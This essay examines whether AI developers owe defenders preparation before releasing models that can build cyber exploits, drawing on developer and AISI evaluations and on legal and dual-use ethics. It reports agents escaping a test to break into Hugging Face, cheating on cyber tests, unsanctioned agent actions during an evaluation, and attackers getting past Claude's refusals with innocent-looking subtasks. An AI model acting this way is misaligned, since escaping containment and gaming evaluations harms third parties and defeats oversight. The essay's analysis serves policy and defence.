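# Whether AI developers must prepare defences before releasing models that enable cyberattacks

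## The release decision and what preparing defences means

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write working code that uses those flaws to break in. Security staff want such a model because it shows them what to repair, while criminals and hostile intelligence services want it because they can exploit the same flaws. The developer's release decision covers who may use the model, from what date, and with which abilities blocked. People disagree about whether the developer must first help defenders prepare, and whether releasing the model without doing so is wrong, negligent or reckless.

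OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its models for cyber risk. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" grade, the first OpenAI model to get there. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to break in or cause damage. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has had no time to fix. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Astra in November 2026 with a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and let only a handful of approved security customers use it.

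### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. One example is CVE-2026-15903, named for its entry in a public catalogue. It was in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript on web pages. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how company researchers used an earlier security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine V8 and found two previously unknown flaws. In one, V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might assume the position was inside the list and skip the usual check on that too. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. Chrome confines web page code to isolated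 areas called sandboxes, and the other flaw offered a way out of one of them.

The researchers confirmed that the two flaws worked together and told Google privately. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google then wrote a patch, a software change that removes a flaw but protects only the people who install it.

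Chrome is close to the best case because it has one rich owner and updates itself. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, is a harder case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a mid-October run in which OpenAI's agents flagged 2,308 possible kernel flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. OpenAI ended up with an exploit and a draft patch for each of 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the cost was about $1,280 per exploit. Shao adds that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown.

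The pace then dropped, as security researchers read every exploit and patch before anything went to the maintainers, the people who look after the kernel's code. These checks were warranted because, in an early run, 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned. After ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had a fix in the kernel's main code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the owners had patched everything. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which the company was still working in November through the reports it had to send.

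Anthropic has met the same bottleneck. It keeps a public ledger of flaws found with its models, including Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). Five months into the programme, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes. VulnCheck puts that at 0.8% of all findings, but nine in ten of those findings had not yet been reported to any maintainer. The fixes amount to about 8% of the findings that had been reported.

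After a fix enters the main code, each Linux distributor and phone maker has to add it to its own version. Each organisation then has to test the update, because it could do harm itself, for example by stopping a hospital's records system, and find a time when the machines can restart. Many organisations never finish. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach report, which looks at flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use. The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year before, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

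According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), defenders closed more flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of instances to patch grew faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government list, 35% of its instances were still open. These figures come from patching records that Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied for the Verizon report. Qualys sells tools for this work, so its conclusion that only automation can close the gap deserves some caution, but the backlog is hard to explain away. It also predates the recent growth in attackers' use of AI to find flaws.

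Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed. OpenAI's researchers expect that even weaker models may soon write exploits for publicly known flaws. Anthropic describes a custom of withholding a flaw's details for about 45 days after a patch so that users can update. Verizon's median time for a full fix was 43 days. At that pace, nearly half of the full fixes would come after the details were released, even though organisations had strong reasons to fix those flaws quickly.

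According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws in the past. Part of the reason is probably that writing an exploit took an expert a lot of time. That constraint is much weaker when an exploit costs $1,280.

### How a company releases a model

A developer's options for responding to an attacker after release depend on how it released the model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's study of how American liability law applies to AI developers, sets out the main forms of release.

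Most leading models run on computers that the company controls. Users send requests through a website or a software connection, but they never hold the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The company can watch for suspicious requests, check who is sending them, train the model to refuse, and cut a user off. But Ramakrishnan cites the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried. A company that learns of a weakness can at least fix it.

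A company can also give different people different amounts of access, which Ramakrishnan calls structured release, or admit groups one after another, which is staged release. In his example, operators of critical digital infrastructure get a new AI system early and patch their own flaws before the public can use it. Access meant to help defenders more than attackers is usually called differential access. The company keeps its controls over each group but also depends on how well the early users guard their accounts. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

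An open-weight release gives up nearly all of this. Anyone can download, copy and alter the model, and someone with modest technical skill can train its refusals away. The developer can no longer monitor use or recall the model. Ramakrishnan also sees real benefits in open release, because it lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings and spreads control over advanced AI beyond a few large companies. But a mistaken release is permanent, so anything defenders need must be ready before the upload.

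OpenAI's Daybreak programme divides access into three levels. Ordinary customers get a general model behind filters that screen cyber requests. Vetted defenders on the "Blue" tier get a general model without those filters, and users on the "Red" tier, which is for advanced, authorised security testing, get models trained for that work. In August OpenAI measured how often each version complied with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, the same model on the Blue tier with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber on the Red tier with 95.0%. If OpenAI's figures from its own test are right, removing the filters made almost no difference to such requests because the model was trained to refuse them. Blue users still get help with finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malicious software.

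### Four kinds of preparation

"Preparing defences" can mean building safeguards that make a model refuse to help attackers. These protect everyone at once, including people who have never heard of the model, and require no work from hospitals or schools. But they don't fix the flaws that attackers exploit, which remain if someone bypasses the safeguards or another developer releases a similar model without them. They also get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work by mistake. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers, who can take an open-weight model and remove its refusals.

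Early access gives defenders a head start, a period in which they can use the model and the general public cannot. By November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had programmes that gave vetted defenders abilities their public models might block. The organisations that benefit are those with staff who can run the model and act on what it finds. Just Security points to the schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences, some of which run systems so old that no patches exist. Although a large bank can use a head start the same week, a small water company may see no benefit unless its suppliers pass one on.

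The developer can instead search for flaws itself and report them before release, as OpenAI did with V8. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker Mozilla has begun to fix, and 304 critical Linux findings that OpenAI passed on with proposed patches. This approach reaches people who never joined any programme, because everyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes. It also creates a great deal of work for the software's maintainers. The Linux maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

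There is therefore a case for giving money and staff to those who cannot fix flaws themselves. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, alongside $100 million in credits for using its model, Just Security reports. The credits fund more searching and perhaps draft patches, but a maintainer with a long queue mostly lacks skilled people's time. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for the professionals who protect power grids and water systems, according to The Vanguard USA, and says it is using computing power to find and patch open-source flaws free of charge.

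A company can do one of these four kinds of preparation well and neglect the rest. It might refuse attackers diligently but never report a flaw, or send a thousand reports to a project with two volunteers and offer no help with the fixes. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can use safeguards to delay attackers while patches spread. An open-weight developer cannot count on that delay, so it has to rely on the other three kinds of preparation.

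### Duty, negligence and recklessness

The caretaker of an apartment building may have three kinds of reason to check a worn front-door latch every night, and any of them can exist without the others. If caretakers generally check such latches, doing so is good practice, and one who skips it may harm only his reputation. He may also have a moral duty to the tenants to check, whether or not any law requires it. And a court may find that he owes them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a given class of people, in which case an injured tenant can sue.

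Suppose a burglar enters a building through a door whose latch has failed. The caretaker was negligent if he owed the tenants a duty of care and forgot to check the latch when a reasonable caretaker would have checked it. He was reckless if he knew the latch had failed, had heard about break-ins on the street that week, had a cheap bolt in his toolbox and went home anyway. Recklessness means going ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk that one could have reduced with comparatively little effort or expense. In both cases the caretaker only enabled a crime that the burglar chose to commit, and how far that choice reduces the caretaker's responsibility is a hard question in ethics and in law.

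A developer that never checked what its model could do for attackers resembles the forgetful caretaker. One that graded its own model "Critical" and then released it without precautions looks more like the other caretaker, since it can hardly deny that it knew. It could still argue about cost, because months of delay cost more than a bolt from the toolbox. Ramakrishnan expects the law of negligence to govern most such cases until legislatures do more, and he warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating their models' risks at all.

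### When the developer's own agent attacks

In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later and afterwards paused the training of new models for two weeks. Astra was not involved. The attack did not follow from a decision to let the public use a model. OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outsider chose the attack, so there is no outside attacker to share the blame.

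OpenAI says its safety work on Astra covers both misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model, but these dangers need different remedies. Early access can help hospitals prepare for attacks by criminals with paid accounts, whereas a sealed test environment only helps contain the model during testing.

### What an assessor must decide

A company's release board, a regulator and a court would all have to answer much the same questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions pointless.

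1. What does the model let attackers do that they could not already do, or could do only slowly and at great expense? If the answer is "very little", the case for special preparation is weak.
2. Does the developer owe anything to people whom a stranger might attack with the model?
3. What do computer security, and other fields that produce dangerous knowledge, expect of someone in a comparable position?
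4. Which of the four kinds of preparation has the developer carried out, and have the repairs reached the machines that need them?
5. How long should defenders have the model before everyone else does?
6. If an attack follows the release, did the developer fail to take reasonable care, or did it knowingly run a serious risk that it could have reduced cheaply? And does a statute already settle the matter?

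## Finding out before release what a model adds to attackers

We can fairly blame a developer for leaving people unprepared for a danger only if it knew about the danger before releasing its model, or would have known if it had tested the model properly. Testing has to cover what the model adds to attackers' abilities as well as what it can do. A model that can break into a neglected office network adds little if criminals can already do the same with a free tool.

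### Tests on known flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Testers can easily repeat the same challenges on every new model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a 73% success rate for that model on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports a similar rise at OpenAI, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them, and OpenAI had retired its own set by the time it released Astra.

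Harder tests use real flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one called ExploitBench, built on 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model gets the faulty code, the patch and a short description of the bug. It must then progress from triggering the flaw to running commands of its choice. An attacker who studies a new patch is in much the same position. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

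OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then tested it on 20 V8 flaws that became public only after its training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

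Memorised answers matter less in a cyber test than in a maths exam, because many organisations run unpatched software and a model that only remembers old exploits is still useful to criminals. But a high score on old flaws is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new ones. Someone also has to check how the model reached the flag before trusting the score, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

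### A simulated company network

Besides breaking into a program, someone attacking an organisation has to look around the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and find the data worth taking. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test whether a model can do all of this in sequence. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. The model works alone with standard hacking tools. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

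In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

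With only ten attempts, the gap between 3 and 6 could be partly luck, though the Cooling Tower result makes that less likely. AISI points out that a model can improve a lot between two versions with the same name. A developer that tests an early version in March and releases a later one in May therefore hasn't tested the model it released.

Success also depends on how much text the tester lets the model process. Models process text in small chunks called tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. A determined attacker may allow more, so a poor result sometimes means only that the tester stopped too early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company grades dangerous abilities, therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

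No one monitors AISI's simulated network, though, and it lacks security software that companies often install. The model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. That might somewhat reassure a bank, but it probably shouldn't reassure a school district with one IT technician, because the district's network may be much like the simulated one.

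Developers also had warning of how quickly these abilities were growing. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks that leading models can complete four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. The exact figures are uncertain, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more and the two newest models solve nearly all of them, but developers who followed the estimates had reason to expect another jump.

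### Searching real software for unknown flaws

Testers have to let a model try to break into well-protected software with no publicly known way in to learn whether it can. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, then asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas, because the purpose was to see what the model could do without human guidance.

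Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The kernel attack, which turned an ordinary user's access into full control, took less than 12 hours.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI. In its FrontierCyber test, Irregular gives a model current software or hardware and a goal, without planting a flaw or suggesting a route. On an up-to-date phone, for instance, Astra found how an app with permission to read text messages could also alter and delete them. The table shows some of Irregular's results alongside OpenAI's.

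| What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how compiled programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
| Break 22 software targets, nearly all through zero-days | 1 | 10 | OpenAI |
| Reach 226 goals on real software and hardware | 34 | 86 | Irregular |
| Carry out attacks with many stages (average success) | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
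| Evade detection (average success) | 51% | 52% | Irregular |

The last row matters because AISI's network had no defenders. Astra is much better than Sol at finding ways in but, on this evidence, hardly any better at staying hidden. An alert security team may therefore still catch it, but organisations without such a team lack that protection.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. The sandbox was off in Irregular's browser example, whereas OpenAI reports that the official release was completely compromised. The two companies may have used different targets and budgets, or may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI is sensibly withholding the product names because some systems may remain unpatched, but this means outsiders cannot yet verify the most alarming result.

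### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI worries that such a model could lead to more of the attacks that already happen. A model is Critical if it poses a new kind of threat, for example by building zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before outsiders can use a High model, but for a Critical model it requires them during development.

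The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closed one regional hospital for a month would fall far short of that. A model rated below High may therefore still endanger the hospital, and its developer couldn't use the rating to show that such an attack was unforeseeable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and points out that a model might help human attackers enormously before it automates anything.

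OpenAI warned publicly about its models well before Astra. In December 2025, Axios reports, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, citing the V8 tests and the browser and kernel attacks, and it released the model two days later.

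OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its threshold for Critical, though it rewrote its grading rules while grading the model, which invites suspicion. The definition it applied in September matches the one from April 2025 almost word for word. It is debatable whether one browser and one kernel, even with Irregular's zero-days in databases and phones, amount to the "many" systems in that definition. OpenAI made an overall judgement, and another assessor might have rated the model only High.

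7 August matters more than 1 September in judging what OpenAI knew. A company that cannot rule out a danger of this size already has reason to prepare for it, whatever grade it later assigns.

### Attacks that have already happened

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers split the job into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Some of the passwords the model reported obtaining didn't work, and the group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. The attackers mainly gained speed and labour, which is close to the danger that OpenAI's High level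 describes.

Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had developed a zero-day with the help of AI. A single case can't show how common this is, but it shows that attackers have used AI for more than running familiar tools faster. CNA reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious cyber groups.

These accounts come from companies that sell AI models, and each company sees only part of the misuse. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude on its own servers, but nobody can monitor a model that a criminal has downloaded. The accounts therefore probably overrepresent attackers careless enough to get caught. Even so, a developer that releases a strong model after these disclosures can't say that criminal or state use was a remote possibility.

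### How much each new model adds

Some security specialists doubt that the newest models add as much as their makers claim. These sceptics, including the security writer Bruce Schneier and Isaac Evans of the code-checking company Semgrep, argue that older or smaller models can find the same software flaws. If they are right, holding back the newest model protects very few people, because attackers already have what they need.

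AISI's results give the sceptics some support. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" challenges, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its lead on the simulated network was also brief. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models averaged around 22 of the 32 steps. Developers also have a commercial reason to describe their products as alarmingly powerful, which is one reason to want a tester like AISI. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and can compare models like for like.

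The main reply is that finding a flaw is much easier when someone has already said where to look. A small model shown only the twenty faulty lines may well notice what is wrong with them. An attacker facing millions of lines doesn't know which twenty to show it, and after finding the flaw still has to write an exploit and get through the rest of the network. The newer models have a larger advantage on these longer tasks. Opus 4.6 matched Mythos Preview on the apprentice challenges but fell six steps behind it on the simulated network. Irregular found that Astra exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, and OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that each success cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming both models have the same price per token.

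So the sceptics are probably right about spotting individual flaws in a given piece of code, but much less right about building exploits and linking them together. None of these tests fully settles the matter, because none compares attackers who have the new model with similar attackers who don't. OpenAI does ask whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money that attackers need in scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or the disruption of industrial controls. That is the right question, but the answer rests partly on expert judgement.

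Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. OpenAI's framework counts a risk as "net new" if attackers couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. A sceptic compares Astra with the models anyone could use last month. Nearly every recent model adds a great deal to what attackers could do in 2021, but many add little to what they could do last month. If the comparison with last month were the only test, each developer could point to the previous model and none would ever have to prepare, even though the small steps had added up to a large change.

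A sensible assessor would consider what attackers can already get, because withholding something they already have does no good. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. But the existence of a similar model is a weak justification for releasing another if the existing one is strictly controlled. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, says publicly what it is doing, remains more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

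### What the developer can be said to have known

Different test results make different attacks foreseeable. A good score on capture-the-flag challenges is mostly a reason to test further. Once a model has completed an attack on AISI's simulated network, its developer should expect someone to use it against small organisations with poor security. If a model produces a working attack on the current version of a browser, even careful users are at risk, because there is no patch for them to install. The developer can foresee these attacks without knowing which hospital or browser user will be harmed, though how precisely a court would require it to foresee the harm is a separate legal question.

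Results from other companies' models are also evidence of what a developer's own model might do. After AISI reported that models from two developers could finish its network, the maker of a third model of similar general ability had good reason to check whether its model could too. After the espionage campaign, every developer also had reason to expect attackers to lie about their purpose to get past a model's refusals.

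A developer's published warning is the most direct evidence that it knew of a danger. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August names the model and describes the danger in the company's own words, so a claimant would hardly need an expert to show that OpenAI knew. It would be harder to prove that a rival knew if it had an equally capable model but no test results. The company that tested its model could therefore be accused of recklessness, while the less careful one might face only a negligence claim.

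This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer fewer tests, vaguer reports, or keeping the worst findings private. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating their models applies here. The effect is evidently not overwhelming, since OpenAI kept publishing damaging results about Astra in a year when it was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in. Publishing also benefits a company, for example by earning the trust of security customers. But we can learn little from the companies that publish about how much testing the others leave undone.

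Testing can also cause harm directly. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This is a better reason to isolate tests properly than to test less.

Assessors can reduce developers' incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as a fault in itself. A release board could refuse to consider a model without test results for the version the company plans to ship. A regulator or court could ask what a competent tester with a realistic budget would have found, and judge the developer as if it had known this, whether or not it ran the test. A developer that found the danger, disclosed it and acted on it would then have a better defence than one that never tested, because its records would show the care it took.

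## Whether enabling other people's attacks creates a moral duty

A developer whose model can produce working attacks does not carry out any of them. Criminals and spies do that, and they choose their own targets. Many people nevertheless think the developer owes something to a hospital that one of its users might attack. Their argument has five steps:

1. By releasing the model, the developer creates a foreseeable risk to people who did not accept it.
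2. It profits from doing so.
3. It can reduce the risk at a bearable cost.
4. Nobody else can act before the release.
5. Anyone in this position ought to reduce the risk before going ahead, even if the harm would come about through another person's crime.

If all five hold, the developer ought to prepare defences before it releases the model.

The steps are easier to test with an imaginary locksmith who invents a cheap pick that opens nearly every front door in town. The pick would help both burglars and people who have locked themselves out. She could show it to the lock makers and wait for them to send out a stronger part before she sells the pick, or she could start selling it tomorrow.

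### Risk to people who never agreed to it

Tests can show a developer what kinds of attack to expect, so the risk is often foreseeable. It is less clear whether the people exposed to the risk have accepted it. A hospital that connects its records to the internet accepts some risk of a break-in, much as a driver accepts some risk from other drivers. But it set its security budget for the attackers of the time, and never agreed to face much more capable attackers at short notice. Its patients agreed to even less, since people who need emergency care don't check a hospital's security first.

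But lack of consent alone can't settle the matter, because no one could build a road or sell a car if everyone exposed to the danger had to agree first. People at risk can reasonably expect whoever endangers them to have a good reason and to keep the danger as low as is practical.

Most makers of ordinary goods meet that standard without doing anything special. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of kitchen knives, which people need every day but are used in at least half of knife crimes. The paper therefore considers a narrower test for dual-use technology: a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. Unlike a knife attacker, who must be near the victim, a person with a capable model can attack hundreds of networks from another continent.

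*Dual-use decision making* quotes a simple measure of such dangers from the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, who multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises a small hospital's yearly chance of an attack that closes it for a week from 2% to 3%. No single hospital would notice the change, but across 5,000 such hospitals it means 50 extra closures a year. Preparation that halved the increase would prevent 25 of them.

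Miller and Selgelid admit that the measure is crude, and it leaves out who suffers the harm. A release might prevent more hospital closures than it causes, because security teams use the model too, and the total would then favour releasing. But the hospitals that closed would probably be those without a security team, and they would have a fair complaint if a cheap precaution could have protected them.

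### What the developer gains and what it can do

The duty doesn't depend on profit. A university that released a model for free would endanger the same hospitals as a company that sold an equally capable one. Profit matters more in deciding who should pay for precautions. If a company earns money from something that puts others at risk, it seems fair to fund the precautions from those earnings rather than from the hospitals' budgets.

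This reason has limits, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Those benefits matter in ethics too. If thousands of security researchers use a free open-weight model, its developer isn't paid for much of the value it creates. That makes it less obvious that the developer should pay for every precaution, though it should still test the model before uploading it.

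Whether a developer can afford to prepare depends on the kind of preparation. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits cost about $1.2 million at its figure of $1,280 each, not counting the staff who checked them. A large developer can afford that. Delaying a release for months costs far more in lost sales, and defenders can't use the model in the meantime. A developer may therefore have a duty to report and patch vulnerabilities even if it has no duty to delay the release.

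*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) presents a similar idea about companies whose civilian AI products are likely to be used in wars. It sets out three linked, technically feasible actions that these developers must take to reduce or eliminate their moral responsibility for foreseeable outcomes. The paper is probably right that developers can eliminate this responsibility, because a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong if an attack happens anyway, though it may still have reason to help the victims.

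Some developers can't afford much preparation. A small company could give fewer people access to its model, or ask a larger company or a public institute to help with testing. But a lack of money doesn't entitle it to skip the precautions, any more than it entitles a haulier who can't pay for new brakes to drive the lorry without them.

Others can act before a model is released. Hospitals can install old patches, and governments can pay for better security without having seen the model. But only the developer knows what the model can do, chooses the release date and can let others try it early. Outside testers such as AISI share some of this knowledge, but only when a company lets them in. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models, and he is worried enough to call for regulation under which government bodies or neutral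 experts would check their work. Certain precautions therefore depend on the developer until it shares the model or a rival builds an equally capable one.

### When another person chooses the crime

A defender of the locksmith could say that the burglar is an adult who could have chosen not to break in, and that blaming the locksmith for the burglary treats him as if he had no choice. The defender could add that this would make every shopkeeper answerable for the worst plans of every customer, and that people can't make and sell useful things if they must first check each buyer's intentions.

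The attacker deserves most of the blame, and the developer doesn't share his aims. *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) starts from the concepts of responsibility and complicity and describes a basic conflict between the freedom of science and the duty to avoid causing harm. A developer that sells to the general public is hardly an accomplice in the usual sense, because it takes no part in any particular plan. But blaming the attacker doesn't require blaming the developer less. If a guard carelessly leaves a bank vault open and a thief empties it, the thief is no less guilty, and the guard is still responsible for his carelessness.

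Another person's free choice reduces the enabler's responsibility much more in some cases than in others. We would hardly blame the locksmith for selling an ordinary screwdriver that a burglar then used, but we would blame her a good deal for selling her new pick to a burglar who had asked her which houses were empty this week. The burglar chooses just as freely in both cases. The cases differ in how likely the crime was given what she knew, how much her product added to what he could already do, and how easily she could have protected the residents.

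A developer is usually between these two cases. It doesn't know which customers will turn out to be criminals, but with enough customers it can be nearly certain that some will. That gives it a reason to take precautions that work whoever the criminals are, but not to refuse any particular customer.

Enabling harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A passer-by who ignores a burglary leaves the residents no worse off, but a locksmith who helps the burglar makes their home less safe. Small hospitals have long had some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Nobody arranged this for them, but they relied on it, and releasing a model that enables cyberattacks can take it away.

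Good intentions don't remove this responsibility. In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) argues that focusing on what researchers intended misses how harm arises as others pass on their work and put it to new uses. Science academies in more than 60 countries have taken the same view, endorsing a 2005 InterAcademy Panel statement that a scientist's good conscience doesn't justify ignoring possible misuse (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*).

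Some researchers reply that their job is to produce knowledge and that others should decide how people use it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view "scientific isolationism". It would be reasonable if moral labour were divided like other labour, with scientists making discoveries and regulators or police controlling their use. But this division only works if regulators and police know about a discovery in advance and have time to act. If a developer releases a model without warning, regulators cannot protect a hospital that day against an ability that only the developer has measured.

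People also disagree about where the danger comes from. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes those who locate it in the technology's properties, in the user's intentions or in the social setting. He prefers the last view, with elements of the other two. The first view supports training models to refuse harmful requests, the second supports vetting customers, and the third supports patching vulnerable software. If Hähnel is right, a developer can make a release much less dangerous without changing the model, for example by getting hospitals' faulty software patched first.

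### What dual-use ethics asks of scientists

Biologists faced a similar question when people began to worry that terrorists might use published research. *Taking due care* (2008), by Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, sets conditions for what counts as preventable harm. It concludes that life scientists are responsible for harm that is foreseeable and highly probable, but not for every task that might reduce the threat.

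A model release can meet the foreseeability condition fairly easily, because test results show which attacks to expect. High probability is harder to establish. Somebody will almost certainly try to misuse a leading model, but the chance that any particular hospital will suffer is low, and the attacker might have succeeded anyway. A developer could make almost any harm look improbable by describing it narrowly enough. It makes more sense to ask how likely a kind of attack is across everyone exposed to it, because a precaution such as a browser patch protects all of them.

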